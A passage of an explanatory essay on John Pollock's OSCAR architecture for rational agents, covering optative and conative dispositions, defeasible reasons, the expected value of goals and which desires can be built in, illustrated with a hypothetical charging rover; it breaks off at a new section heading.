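# Optative dispositions in artificial agents: how desires are built in, conditioned and revised by reasoning

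## What is an optative disposition?

An optative disposition is a tendency to adopt a goal without first reasoning that the goal is worth having. For example, a hungry person wants to eat without needing an argument for it. The term comes from the philosopher John Pollock, who used it in designing OSCAR, a computer architecture for a rational agent. His *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) sets out the theory. Some optative dispositions are built in, and others are learned through conditioning, in which an event or action comes to motivate the agent through its link with reward or punishment.

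In a hypothetical example, engineers build a sample-collecting rover that wants to recharge whenever its battery runs low. The low battery triggers this desire directly, so the rover doesn't have to work out that recharging is a good idea. The base has several chargers, one of which has a blue light. In its first weeks, the rover happens to get its fastest charges from that one, and it comes to want the blue-lit charger, driving past others that would work as well. The rover now has a built-in desire for power and a conditioned desire for the blue-lit charger. It didn't acquire either desire by reasoning, but it can reason about whether each is a good one to have.

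### Rationality as a design problem

Hitchcock (1999), in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*, writes that Pollock "is trying to build a person", and this ambition shaped his method. Philosophers mostly study rationality by consulting their intuitions about cases. Pollock, in *Rational Cognition*, an undated draft of a book, grants that this has had successes, but it leaves open why rational thought should have the structure that the intuitions reveal, and what would be wrong with an agent that worked differently. He therefore took the "design stance", a phrase he borrowed from Daniel Dennett, which means asking how to build an agent that can cope with a difficult world and treating rationality as the solution to that engineering problem. Hitchcock explains the difference with a car. A description of how cars behave includes the fact that turning the wheel left sends the car left, but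 we need the design stance to ask whether a steering wheel was a sensible thing to put in a car.

The right design for an agent may depend on its purpose, which need not be survival, as the example of a kamikaze robot shows. But Pollock argues that much the same equipment (a rich system of mental representation, the ability to reason and to revise conclusions, and long-range planning) seems to help with a wide range of purposes, so one can compare designs from a fairly neutral position. This conjecture is plausible but unproven. It means the theory need not copy human beings in every detail. For example, people seem to have no built-in grasp of the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P", and have to learn it. A machine that had it from the start would be no less rational. Similarly, a rover can be a rational agent without anything like human appetites.

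### Once round the loop

In *Evaluative Cognition* (2001), Pollock describes an agent that forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as it believes it to be, adopts goals, makes plans and acts on them. Its actions change the world, its beliefs change in turn, and the cycle repeats. Pollock calls this the doxastic-conative loop, after the philosophers' words for believing (doxastic) and for liking or wanting (conative).

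The rover's instruments give it the beliefs that its battery is at 15 per cent and that the base is 400 metres away. The rover then evaluates its situation. According to Pollock's chapter *The Theoretical Basis*, OSCAR begins with a situation-evaluator, which produces a degree of liking for the agent's present situation in response to the agent's beliefs about it. In a person, this situation-liking is a feeling, something like satisfaction with how things are going, and it comes in degrees but without numbers. A machine can instead read it as a number, which in the rover's case falls as the battery drains.

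The rover also needs a goal, which is a partial description of how it wants the world to be. "Battery charged" is enough, without specifying the weather or the position of every stone. Pollock's argument for goals rests largely on the number of states an agent would have to consider without them. In theory, an agent without goals could compute the best action for every possible state of the world. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts affected what it should do, which is unrealistically few, there would be 2^300 states. That is about 10^90, more than the roughly 10^78 elementary particles in the universe. An agent with a goal can look only for plans that would achieve it.

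OSCAR conducts this search as a series of questions. The architecture has a standing interest in finding suitable goals, which are roughly goals whose achievement the agent can expect to like better than what would otherwise happen. When it finds one, the reasoner asks which plan for reaching that goal it should adopt. Once the rover has a plan, such as driving round the crater and docking, the reasoner asks whether the conditions for the first step hold. If they do, a module called the action-initiator starts the wheels. After the rover docks and its battery fills, the cycle begins again with different beliefs.

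A plan can reach its goal and still be bad. The short route to the base might cross soft sand and wear out a motor, so the agent has to compare plans by all their expected effects. But there are infinitely many possible plans, and the agent can compare only those it has thought of, so it must be ready to drop an adopted plan when it finds a better one.

Pollock divides the work of the loop between epistemic cognition, which settles what to believe, and practical cognition, which settles what to do. He argues that these are separate processes because they should handle ties differently. If Jones tells you that it is raining and Smith, whom you trust just as much, tells you that it is not, you should suspend judgement. But if two actions are equally good, you should pick one at random. Buridan's ass, in the medieval story, failed to do this and starved between two equally good bales of hay.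 Likewise, the rover should trust neither of two equally reliable gauges that disagree, but if two chargers are equally good it should use either.

OSCAR nevertheless leaves most of the work of practical cognition to epistemic cognition, using a technique Pollock called "doxastification". Adopting a plan corresponds to a belief that the plan should be adopted, and the ordinary reasoner can argue for and against that belief like any other. The designer therefore doesn't need to build a second reasoner for plans. When Pollock described the scheme, he had programmed the reasoner but not yet all of the practical side. Epistemic cognition also gives practical cognition new goals. The rover can't work out by reasoning alone whether another machine has occupied the charger, so epistemic cognition produces the goal of finding out, and the rover has to go and look. Pollock calls the resulting states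 epistemic desires. His example is wanting to know the time, which leads a person to look at a clock.

### Fast modules and defeasible reasons

Deliberation takes time. An agent that stopped to deliberate with its hand on something very hot would, as Hitchcock remarks, suffer a severe burn before it reached a conclusion. Pollock's agents therefore rely heavily on quick-and-inflexible modules, which are fast special-purpose processes used in place of explicit reasoning. His stock example is catching a baseball. Reasoning about parabolas would take a fielder too long, but people have a module that predicts the ball's path almost at once. The module is fast partly because it relies on assumptions, including that nothing is in the way. If the ball is going to hit a tree, Pollock observes, the fielder must wait to see its new path before predicting where it will go.

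In Pollock's lecture slides, *Rational Agents*, explicit reasoning handles cases to which the modules do not apply, and it monitors the modules' output and overrides it where necessary. Such an agent therefore does most things without reasoning, but it is rational because reasoning can intervene.

An agent needs a way to cancel a conclusion it has already drawn. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Pollock (2013) writes that the seminal idea of OSCAR is that an intelligent agent must function while ignorant of most matters of fact. Such an agent cannot wait for proof, so it works with defeasible reasons, each of which supports a conclusion until a further consideration, a defeater, cancels it.

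If the rover's gauge reads 15 per cent, the rover has a defeasible reason to believe that its battery is low. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, such as the rover's memory of just spending six hours on a working charger. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between reason and conclusion. Pollock defines it as a reason for denying that the premises would not be true unless the conclusion were true. If the rover learns that the gauge sticks in the cold, it loses its evidence that the battery is low without gaining any evidence that the battery is full. Pollock held that these are the only two kinds of defeater, but admitted that this claim was somewhat controversial.

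Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the rover learns that the gauge sticks only below minus 40 degrees and that today is much warmer, the undercutting defeater is defeated and the original conclusion is restored. A belief is justified at a given stage of reasoning if some undefeated argument supports it at that stage, though further reasoning may change whether it is justified. Pollock calls defeasible conclusions "innocent until proven guilty", and the agent may act on the belief in the meantime.

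### Goals by default

*The Theoretical Basis* defines optative dispositions as quick-and-inflexible modules for choosing goals. An agent needs them because it must act before it has the general knowledge required to judge goals by reasoning. They do for goals what the fielder's module does for beliefs about the ball. At least in human beings, they produce desires, which are states that encode goals and start planning for them. Desires that arise in this way can be called default desires.

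In Pollock's design of OSCAR, perception and desire formation both supply input to the reasoner, and he treats them in similar ways. Just as something looking red gives the agent a defeasible reason to believe that it is red, desiring something gives the agent a defeasible reason to choose it as a goal. That reason is defeated if the agent believes that the thing's expected likability is too low, meaning that the agent would not on average like the result enough. The rover's desire for the blue-lit charger is therefore a reason to go there until the rover learns, for example, that the charger has burnt out.

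Optative dispositions are only some of the modules on the practical side. Hitchcock's list of practical modules includes the desires to alleviate hunger, avoid pain and pursue pleasure, which he classes as built-in optative dispositions. It also includes emotions such as embarrassment and indignation, feature-liking (a liking for a type of situation, such as eating Greek food), and the mechanism that creates new optative dispositions through conditioning.

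Conative dispositions are much easier to confuse with optative ones. A conative disposition is a tendency to like or dislike one's present situation in response to some input, whereas an optative disposition gives the agent a goal. Hunger, thirst, fatigue and pain can all affect an agent's situation-liking before it has formed any belief about them, and beliefs can later acquire the same power through conditioning. Several conative dispositions may be active at once, and their outputs combine into one overall degree of liking. In the rover, a low battery triggers both kinds of disposition, so its situation-liking drops and it wants to recharge. But the engineers could have built in either one without the other. A rover could dislike low power but have no tendency to do anything about it until it had reasoned out what would help, or it could head for a charger whenever its battery ran down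 without any change in its situation-liking.

Pollock's own texts make it easy to confuse desires with likings. His 1995 theory uses optative dispositions and his 2001 paper uses conative dispositions, and he says of both kinds that some are built in and others acquired by conditioning. His diagram of the loop in *Evaluative Cognition* has the label "desires", while a nearly identical one in *Rational Cognition* has "likes and dislikes". The distinction matters because Pollock criticises desires by appeal to likings: he asks whether the agent would like its situation better if it got what it wanted. Anyone who confuses the two will treat wanting something as evidence that it is likable, which makes it hard to see how a desire could ever be mistaken.

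### Three kinds of desire

The traditional model of practical reasoning, which goes back to Aristotle and has its classic modern statement in Hume, uses only beliefs and desires. Michael Bratman added intentions, the plans for the future that an agent has settled on. Hitchcock, in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), counts seven kinds of state in Pollock's model: beliefs, intentions, situation-likings, feature-likings and three kinds of desire.

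A primitive desire encodes a goal and starts planning. It need not be instinctive. The rover's default desire for power is primitive, but so is a desire it reaches by reasoning, such as the desire to map the crater before the dust season because the map would improve its later work. An instrumental desire arises when an agent adopts an incomplete plan, and it prompts the agent to fill in the rest. Hitchcock's example is his wish to get his paper to the journal's editor by the deadline so that it will appear in the issue. Similarly, the rover acquires an instrumental desire to get round the crater once it has decided to recharge at the base.

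Neither of these makes the rover move by itself. Plans often leave open when to carry out a step, so the agent also needs present-tense action desires, which are desires to do something now. An adopted plan can produce such a desire. An optative disposition can also produce one directly, as when the rover passes a charger with its battery low and wants to dock at once. When several of these desires conflict, the agent acts on the strongest. An optative disposition can therefore affect behaviour either by giving the planner a goal or by prompting an action without planning.

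Pollock calls an agent fully rational if its explicit reasoning always overrides its quick-and-inflexible modules when the two conflict. Such an agent keeps a default desire until it concludes through reasoning that the desire's goal is unsuitable.

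## What makes a goal suitable?

Pollock counts a goal as suitable if the agent can expect to like the result better than what would otherwise happen. His test appeals to the agent's own liking because he thinks an agent reasons in order to make the world more to its liking. In *The Phylogeny of Rationality*, Pollock (1993) judges whole systems of cognition the same way, by how likely they are to bring about situations the agent likes. This invites the charge of egoism, but we first need to state the standard exactly, because people use "like" for several different attitudes.

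### The traveller

In Pollock's main example, a woman feels sure that she would enjoy foreign travel and comes to want it badly. When she goes, the flights bore her, she hates the food, and she is frightened to be among strangers speaking a language she doesn't know. She stops wanting to travel. We would think her irrational if she didn't, even though she got exactly what she wanted. If desires were the final measure of value, as Hume thought, she would have no reason to complain.

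Her mistake about travel could be a forecasting error that leaves her underlying desires sound. People mostly want travel for what it is likely to bring, such as beautiful sights and interesting company, so its value depends on the value of those outcomes and on their probabilities. She overestimated that value because she forgot about the cramped seats and the jet lag. But she had thought about the food and looked forward to it, and she was wrong about whether she would like it. Her dislike of it shows that even a desire for something as simple as a new taste can be mistaken.

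The final measure may be what she likes rather than what she wants, but Pollock continues the story to show that "likes" is ambiguous. The woman spends years travelling the world without ever enjoying a trip or quite noticing that she doesn't. If you ask her whether she likes foreign travel, she says that she really does. Pollock thinks she is right in one sense, because she has a feature-liking for travel, an attitude towards that type of situation. But travel doesn't tend to make her enjoy herself. That is a statistical fact about her, and she can be unaware of it, just as she can be unaware of her average pulse.

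Neuroeconomists draw similar distinctions. *Liking as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) distinguishes how much people like an outcome when it arrives from how much they expected to like it and how much they remember liking it. These quantities can diverge, and the globe-trotter could discover the divergence by paying attention. Elijah Millgram describes a character, Michelle, who learns from experience that bringing a tree back to life is pleasurable, and then that the pleasure comes from the challenge. He compares this to ordinary induction. Pollock's theory requires this kind of learning because he thinks people's feature-likings serve as stored estimates of how much various things will improve their situation. His later book *Thinking about Acting* develops the theory and devotes a chapter to "evaluative induction".

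The globe-trotter ignored her situation-liking, meaning how she felt about her situation while she was on the plane or at the table. Pollock makes this the final standard, so if travel doesn't cause her to like her situation, she has reason to give up both her desire to travel and her feature-liking for travel. Hitchcock observes that every other evaluative attitude in the model is open to evaluative criticism, which goes beyond finding fault with the beliefs behind the attitude.

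Pollock concludes that situation-liking has no object. He argues that it can't be a liking of the entire possible world in which the agent lives, past and future included, because a man having a tooth filled today will like his situation better tomorrow, although he lives in the same world on both days and knows about the filling on both. He also rejects a single instant of the world as the object, since the things that matter to people take time and their present mood often depends on what they think is coming. For Pollock, situation-liking is a feeling, or rather a conglomerate of all the positive feelings a person can have. It can be described precisely only by its function, which is to supply the valuations from which the agent judges goals and plans. People can introspect it, though not infallibly.

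Pollock acknowledges that his view resembles that of Jeremy Bentham, who held that happiness is the only thing valuable in itself. But Bentham made a claim about what is really valuable, whereas Pollock is describing how an agent evaluates. The traveller's story supports only Pollock's more modest claim, because it shows that we let a person's experience count against her desires, not that only experience is worth having.

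Against the view that such feelings lack an object, *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue. A representation can be inaccurate, so on that view a pleasant feeling could be wrong even in someone whose beliefs were all true, and there would be a further standard beyond the one Pollock treats as final. Pollock could answer that an agent has no reason of its own to care about adaptive value, since he is asking what standard an agent should use, whatever its feelings evolved to track.

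### From liking to likability

Situation-liking depends heavily on beliefs, so false beliefs can distort it. Pollock illustrates this with Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine, which can make the world seem any way the user chooses, without the user knowing he is in it. Pollock imagines that he wants to construct a unified field theory for physics, which is beyond his ability. In the machine he would believe he had done it and be quite content. He thinks this gives him no reason to get in, because he wants to construct the theory, not merely to think he has.

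He therefore measures a situation by its likability, the degree to which the agent would like it if the agent had true beliefs about all its relevant aspects. If a rover's battery ran flat while its gauge was stuck at "full", the rover would still like its situation, but the likability of that situation would be low.

No agent can check its likings against the whole truth, so Pollock turns the definition into a defeasible rule. Liking one's situation is a reason to value it. If the agent discovers that a false belief, or the lack of a true one, affected its liking, the discovery defeats that reason. The agent then has reason to value the situation as much as it would have liked it with better information. More comprehensive corrections take precedence over less comprehensive ones. When the rover learns about the gauge, it should lower its valuation, and if it then learns that its reserve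 battery is full, it should raise the valuation again.

Philosophers disagree about what the experience machine proves. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing* (Kawall 1999) defends mental state theories, on which a person's well-being depends only on their mental states, against the thought experiment. Pollock can avoid much of that dispute because he is asking how an agent should choose its goals. An agent built to change the world needs some such correction whatever is true of human well-being. Without it, jamming the gauge would be as suitable a goal for the rover as charging the battery.

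But the correction may go too far. A reader enjoys the third chapter of a detective story partly because she doesn't know who did it. If she knew, she would enjoy the chapter less, so by the definition her situation is less likable than it feels. Pollock would presumably reply that the murderer's identity isn't a relevant aspect of her situation, but *Evaluative Cognition* gives no rule for telling harmless ignorance from the kind that needs correcting.

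### Adding up liking over time

Plans take time, and an agent's situation-liking can rise and fall while it carries them out. A good plan may begin with an unpleasant stretch and pay off much later. Pollock therefore treats situation-liking as a rate at which value accumulates, much as speed is a rate at which distance accumulates. A scenario is one possible course of events, running from the moment the agent acts (t₀) to the moment it ceases to function (t₁). Its value is the integral of situation-liking over that time:

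scenario-value = ∫ situation-liking(t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

When the liking stays constant over a period, its contribution is the degree of liking multiplied by the length of the period. Pollock's formula uses situation-liking, but his own correction has to apply here too. Otherwise, contented years in the experience machine would count in full.

Suppose, for example, that the rover's drive to the blue-lit charger takes two hours, during which the rover likes its situation 1 unit less than it would if it stayed put. If the charger works, the rover then spends four hours liking its situation 3 units more than it otherwise would. It loses 2 on the drive and gains 12 at the charger, for a net gain of 10. If the charger is faulty, the rover spends all six hours at 1 unit less, for a total loss of 6. For simplicity, suppose that the trip makes no difference after those six hours.

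These figures are differences from what would otherwise happen, and Pollock points out that an agent needs only these differences to choose. It can ignore everything the plan leaves unchanged, which is nearly the whole universe. In his example, a hungry person thinking about a sandwich imagines the slight effort of going to the kitchen and making it, then the pleasure of eating it and the relief of hunger. The person assumes nothing else will make a difference and adds these up.

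The agent usually doesn't know which scenario will come about, so it has to average over them. For any state S, such as eating a bowl of ice cream, Pollock defines the expected value as follows:

EV(S) = EXP(value-caused-by(S) / S occurs)

"Value-caused-by(S)" is the change in situation-liking that S causes, added up over time. "EXP" is the mathematical expectation, and the slash means "given that". If value can take only finitely many amounts v₁, v₂, …, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expectation is the weighted average p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … This definition extends expected likability to things that take time.

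Pollock sees no reason to discount the future, so an hour of contentment in ten years counts as much as an hour today, apart from the chance that the agent won't be there to have it. Double counting is a more awkward problem, because Pollock says that beliefs about the future affect present situation-liking, and *Liking as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* treats liking as a provisional estimate of long-run value. If today's liking already includes an estimate of tomorrow's value, adding the two days together counts part of tomorrow twice. The pleasure of looking forward to dinner does seem to deserve counting in its own right, but that doesn't solve the problem if the liking is a forecast.

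### Ice cream after a pickle

An agent can't recalculate the value of everything each time it considers a goal. Pollock gives it an evaluative database, a store of expected values for types of situation, and suggests that in humans the feature-likings make up this store. The agent keeps only the values that it can't calculate from others.

Suppose an agent has stored a value of 5 for eating a bowl of vanilla ice cream and −1 for eating a dill pickle, but has no value for eating both. By default it adds the two and gets 4. A single feature with no stored value counts as 0, so today being Tuesday doesn't change the total. Pollock justifies these defaults by appealing to how we reason about causes. Unless we have reason to think otherwise, we assume that one thing doesn't cause another, and that a known causal process will still work when we add details to the situation. Ice cream normally gives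 the agent pleasure, so the agent may assume that it will still do so after a pickle.

A friend now offers the agent ice cream on condition that it eats the pickle first. The agent has tried this before and knows that the pickle spoils the ice cream, so the two together are worth only 1. It stores that value, which replaces the default sum of 4. Pollock defines the value of one thing in the context of another as the value of both minus the value of the context. After a pickle, the ice cream is therefore worth 1 − (−1) = 2, compared with 5 on its own. If walking to the friend's house has a value of −2, the outing is worth 2 by the default sum but −1 by the stored value, so the agent should stay at home.

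The agent can add the stored pair's value to the values of other features. If the day is also pleasantly sunny, which is worth 2 by itself, the total is 1 + 2 = 3. When stored pairs overlap, the agent must avoid counting the shared feature twice. Suppose it has also stored a value of 7 for eating ice cream on a hot day. If it eats a pickle and then ice cream on a hot day, both pairs include the ice cream, so the agent adds 1 and 7 and subtracts the ice cream's separate value of 5 to get 3. For features that vary continuously, the agent can store a formula instead of a number. Pollock remarks that an ice cream cone on the moon is worth much less than one in the hand, and a function of distance could cover every case in between.

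Storing values that can be added saves a great deal of memory, because the agent needs only a few hundred entries. Many economists would start instead from a preference ranking, a list of situations from best to worst, but an agent can't add positions on a list. Knowing that ice cream ranks third and a pickle ninetieth doesn't tell it where the two together belong, so each combination needs its own place. Pollock supposes that at least 150 simple features matter to a human being and calculates that the ranking would need at least 2^300 places. That looks too high, since 150 features that are each present or absent give 2^150 combinations, or about 10^45. But he cites an estimate of around 10^9 bits for the capacity of human memory, so even the smaller ranking would be far too large to store.

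This simplification depends on interactions being fairly rare, as Pollock recognises. Hunger, for instance, changes the value of almost every food. A single formula for the effect of hunger might replace thousands of separate entries, but somebody would have to show that human values are regular enough for such a formula to work.

### The blue-lit charger

The rover can now test its conditioned desire. It gains 10 if the blue-lit charger works and loses 6 if the charger is faulty. If the rover thinks the charger has a 0.9 chance of working, the expected value of the goal is

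0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−6) = 9 − 0.6 = 8.4

The goal is suitable. Then the rover learns that a dust storm has damaged most of the chargers, and it lowers the chance to 0.2:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−6) = 2 − 4.8 = −2.8

The goal is now unsuitable only because a belief has changed. The rover still likes a full battery as much as before. The break-even chance is 0.375, and below that the rover should expect to like its situation better if it stays where it is.

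According to *The Theoretical Basis*, the suitability of a goal creates only a defeasible presumption in favour of plans likely to achieve it, so a score of 8.4 doesn't commit the rover to a particular route.

The result also depends on what would otherwise happen. Pollock compares any change of plan with keeping the agent's existing plans, which scores 0 by definition. If the rover has no plan, the alternative to the blue-lit charger is a draining battery. But suppose it already plans to dock at an ordinary charger that is nearer and just as reliable. Going on to the blue-lit one would then only lengthen the drive, so the expected value of the change would be negative. The test can therefore count against the rover's attachment to the blue light even when the blue-lit charger works perfectly, provided the rover has thought of the alternative.

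### Liking without numbers

Pollock thinks it is computationally trivial to let a machine read its situation-liking as a number. Hitchcock calls it an obvious objection to the model that people don't consciously attach a number to how much they like their present situation. But the formulas multiply likings by probabilities and add the results, so they need a cardinal measure, which fixes how much better one situation is than another as well as which is better.

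One established way to get such a measure is from preferences between gambles. If you are indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, then B lies halfway between A and C on your scale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised formal tools of this kind, which take preferences as basic. Pollock needs to derive preferences from stored values instead, because he thinks no agent could store enough preferences to start from them.

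Pollock's 1995 proposal began instead from a "quantitative feel" for differences in liking. If you have been in four situations, and liked a more than b and c more than d, you can often tell whether the first difference was bigger than the second, that is, whether L(a) − L(b) > L(c) − L(d), where L stands for likability. Hitchcock finds this quite plausible, but he doubts the further, rather complicated assumptions that Pollock needs to turn such comparisons into a cardinal measure. For example, the comparisons must be consistent when combined, and people's feelings might not be. If the step from tea to coffee is bigger than the step from bus to tram, and the step from coffee to wine is bigger than the step from tram to train, then the step from tea to wine must be bigger than the step from bus to train.

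*Evaluative Cognition*, which appeared a year before Hitchcock's paper, answers the general problem differently. Pollock argues that people handle many quantities without numbers, using what psychologists call analogue representations. We can see that one line is a little longer than another, or about twice as long, without estimating either in centimetres. Shown three irregular shapes, we can draw a fourth with roughly their average area, which would be extremely difficult to do by measurement. Pollock thinks quick-and-inflexible modules do the equivalent of the arithmetic. For likings, he suggests, we imagine each outcome, notice how much we like it, and then "mush" the outcomes together according to how probable they seem, which gives a rough expected value without using numbers.

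He adds that numerical measurement itself depends on such judgements. Anyone who uses a ruler has to believe that it keeps its length when moved. Measuring it with another ruler can't establish this, since the same doubt applies to that one. At some point people have to judge lengths by eye.

Later philosophy of mind gives the proposal some support. Carruthers (2023) discusses evaluativism, a view he has defended, which holds that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are analogue representations of goodness and badness. Evaluativism competes with imperativism and, even if true, would support Pollock only partly, since he denies that situation-liking represents anything. Hitchcock, in his earlier paper, reports with some surprise that the people he consulted easily rated how good they felt on a scale of 1 to 10. But the ease of giving a rating doesn't show that the step from 3 to 4 is as large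 as the step from 7 to 8.

Pollock successfully answers the complaint that people would have to find numbers in their heads, but he doesn't settle Hitchcock's doubt about the assumptions. We can check our judgement of lengths by laying two rods end to end and comparing them with a third. We can't combine two pleasant afternoons in a comparable way, and by the second we have only a memory of the first. Pollock shows only that human likings could have the structure his formulas need. He admits that the details of any numerical scale for them "remain to be worked out".

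Comparing differences also leaves the zero point of a scale open, as in the choice between Celsius and Kelvin. This is harmless when two scenarios last equally long, but Pollock's scenarios run to the end of the agent's life, and lives differ in length. Ten years at a liking of 2 total 20, and four years at 6 total 24, so the shorter life ranks higher. If we move the zero so that every reading goes up by 3, the totals become 50 and 36, and the longer life ranks higher. To choose between them, an agent needs to know the level of liking at which more time adds no value. The point where liking turns into disliking is a natural candidate, but Pollock's comparison of four situations wouldn't identify it.

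Everyday goals require much less precision. At a 0.9 chance of success, a goal is suitable unless the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain. At a 0.2 chance, it is unsuitable unless the gain is more than four times the loss. Someone who can tell only that the gain and the loss are roughly similar in size can judge both cases correctly.

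## Why does an agent need default desires, and which can be built in?

To test whether a goal is suitable, an agent must already have the goal in mind and some idea of how much it would like the result. A rover on its first day has no goals and has never liked or disliked anything. Pollock holds that such an agent needs some goals by default, because it can't search through everything it might do or wait until it knows what it likes.

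### Goals narrow the search

An agent could in principle plan without goals. A Markov decision planner, a standard tool in AI, builds a tree in which each node is a possible state of the world and each link is an action that leads to another state with some probability. Given a value for every node, it looks for the best policy, which prescribes an action for each state. Pollock objects that the tree is far too big. Describing the world with only 300 yes-or-no facts produces 2^300 states, and even that is a gross simplification. If each particle in the universe could be in only 16 states, the number of states of the universe would have more digits than there are particles. A policy for the simplified world would also make mistakes, because it would treat situations that differed only in a 301st fact as the same.

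In *Rational Cognition*, Pollock concludes that rationality can't require an agent to consider every possible action and choose the best, since no agent with limited resources could do so. Drawing up plans at random and evaluating each one is no better. A goal narrows the search to a few features of the world that the agent can change and that tend to affect how much it likes its situation.

Goals also limit what an agent needs to find out. In *Planning Agents*, Pollock describes his plan for feeding the cat: open a can, empty it into a bowl and put the bowl down. This usually works, but not if the cat is chasing a mouse or is comatose, and the list of exceptions is endless. The list of an action's effects is endless too, since even striking a match very slightly illuminates Alpha Centauri. Most AI planners of the time relied on a human operator to decide beforehand which conditions and effects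 to include, so the operator more or less had to solve the problem before the planner began. An agent that reasons from a goal can consider conditions and effects as they become relevant and can usually ignore the rest.

The large numbers are a problem for a policy stored as a table with one row for every state, but a policy can be much more compact. The rule "If the battery is below 20 per cent, head for the base" covers an astronomical number of states, and a neural network trained to play Go can pick a strong move at once, although the game has around 10^170 legal positions. Pollock's argument therefore supports goals for an agent that works out new plans by reasoning, which is the kind he wanted to build, but it doesn't show that everything that copes with a complicated world must have them.

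### The size of a preference ranking

Pollock also argues that a preference ranking would be too large to store, even after he shortens it as much as he can. The agent can leave out any combination in which the added feature makes no difference. "Ice cream on a Tuesday", for example, ranks the same as "ice cream" and needs no separate entry. The agent then has to rank only combinations of features that matter to it. Pollock supposes that 30 features matter and puts the number of combinations at 2^60, which he gives as approximately 8 × 10^19.

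Pollock's arithmetic needs correcting. 2^60 is about 1.2 × 10^18, and 30 features that a description can either include or leave out give only 2^30 combinations, or about 1.1 × 10^9. Pollock may have had in mind 30 yes-or-no facts for which both answers matter, which would make 60 features. But no situation can be both warm and cold, so a description can treat each fact in only three ways (yes, no or not mentioned), and the total is 3^30, or about 2 × 10^14. A list of 2^60 combinations would exceed the 10^9 bits of human memory a billion times over. A list of 2^30 has about as many entries as memory has bits, so it is too long mainly because each entry takes up more than one bit. His conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin. Each further feature at least doubles the list, so a more realistic number of features would quickly restore the margin.

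In *Thinking about Acting*, Pollock calls it "computationally impossible" to base an agent's values on preferences. But the philosopher Armin Schulz argues in *Preferences vs. Desires* (2015) that computational efficiency doesn't settle whether an agent's basic attitudes are desires, each directed at one thing, or preferences, each comparing two.

Schulz's conclusion seems right as applied to Pollock. Pollock's scheme saves memory because the agent stores numbers it can add, and comparisons can have numbers too. An agent could store that it prefers ice cream to no ice cream by 5, and no pickle to a pickle by 1, and add these numbers in the same way, using no more memory than Pollock's agent. Pollock rules out a complete ranking that records only the order.

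### The first day

The agent's store is empty at the start unless somebody fills it. Under Pollock's default rule, a feature with no stored value counts as 0. A new rover would therefore assign 0 to charging its battery, freezing and driving in circles. A suitable goal must be expected to turn out better than what would otherwise happen. No goal meets that condition, so the rover stays where it is and never learns what it likes.

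An optative disposition breaks this deadlock by giving the rover a goal that it hasn't evaluated. *The Theoretical Basis* calls such shortcuts indispensable in any realistic agent.

Default goals may not be indispensable. The rover could instead begin by acting at random and observing the results. Many programs that learn from reward start this way, with arbitrary initial estimates and occasional random actions. Random action is slow, though, and a rover with one battery may stop working before it learns anything. Default goals are therefore a great advantage to an agent that must keep itself running while it learns, but a very sturdy agent, or one that practised in a simulator, might manage without them.

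The designers could also fill the store in advance, so that the rover would have values to reason from on its first morning and would need no default desires. Pollock finds a difficulty with this approach that also restricts default desires.

### The concept of democracy

Designers who want an agent to value democracy must give the agent a way to represent democracy before they can enter a value for it in the store. Pollock thinks it extremely unlikely that an agent could have this concept without knowing a great deal about the world, and he doubts that the concepts of "mother" and "father" would be much simpler.

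Pollock gives two reasons against designers also supplying the knowledge as a ready-made model of the world. Building the model would take a lot of labour, which he illustrates with Cyc, a long-running project to give computers such a model. The agent would also be brittle, failing wherever the world differed from its model. People learn their model of the world, along with the concepts they use to think about it. Pollock expects any agent that can cope with unrestricted environments to work similarly, though he admits he can't prove it without a general theory of concepts.

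The AI safety researcher Alex Turner reached a related conclusion about biology in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes would have great difficulty specifying a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. Turner compares this to locating the concept of a tree inside a trained neural network. Pollock worries about how much an agent must know to have a concept. Turner's argument is about finding the concept once the agent has it, so it would apply even to a fairly simple concept, as long as people learned it.

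Designers or genes can still build in some things. Responses to bodily states such as hunger are the easiest, since they need no concepts. In the rover, a wire from the voltage sensor would be enough.

Simple concepts of the outside world can also be built in. Pollock's example is a field mouse's innate fear of a hawk's shadow. Fear of a certain shape can be innate because the concept of the shape can be, whereas fear of the hawk itself probably can't. Because the mouse reacts to the shape, it will sometimes flee from a paper kite and may fail to flee from a hawk that casts no shadow, but such a crude detector only has to be right often enough to be useful.

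Pollock's remaining candidates are concepts of the agent itself. A built-in model of the world may fail if the agent finds itself in a different world, but the agent keeps its own structure wherever it goes. Pollock sees no obvious reason not to give an agent innate concepts of itself and of other agents like it, and he suggests that these may play a part in people's natural reactions to property, revenge and moral matters. This suggestion is harder to accept, because even if the concept of revenge is innate, someone who wants revenge needs knowledge of the outside world to recognise who wronged them and how. He calls the whole collection a "rather blunt instrument" and leaves open whether the more complex social feelings could develop from it.

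Designers can build in more concepts, and so more desires, when an agent will operate in a narrower range of environments. If a rover will only ever meet one model of charger, it can leave the factory with the concept of that charger. An agent that might end up anywhere has to start with far fewer concepts and learn the rest, relying on conditioning to attach value to the ones it learns.

### From likings to goals

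Pollock states this limit for stored values and conative dispositions, which both concern what an agent likes. It also applies to optative dispositions, which supply goals, and is stricter for them in one respect. A conative disposition needs concepts only if beliefs trigger it. It produces a feeling without an object, so an animal with no concept of food can still feel worse because it is hungry. An optative disposition has to produce a goal, which describes how the world should be. Low blood sugar may be enough to trigger the desire, but if the goal is to eat some bread, the agent needs the concept of bread.

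A built-in goal can avoid the difficulty by describing only the agent. The built-in desires on Hitchcock's list, such as the desire to avoid pain, all have this form. So does the rover's goal of having its battery charged, which doesn't refer to chargers. A present-tense action desire needs even less. For example, a newborn baby's disposition to suck requires only a trigger and a movement, and the baby sucks before it can have any idea of milk.

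An agent with a built-in goal like this may want its hunger to end without knowing that food would end it, so it still has to discover the means. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way. Engineers set a numerical reward, which makes the behaviour that led to it more likely, but the system has to find that behaviour itself.

### Rewards for a simulated animal

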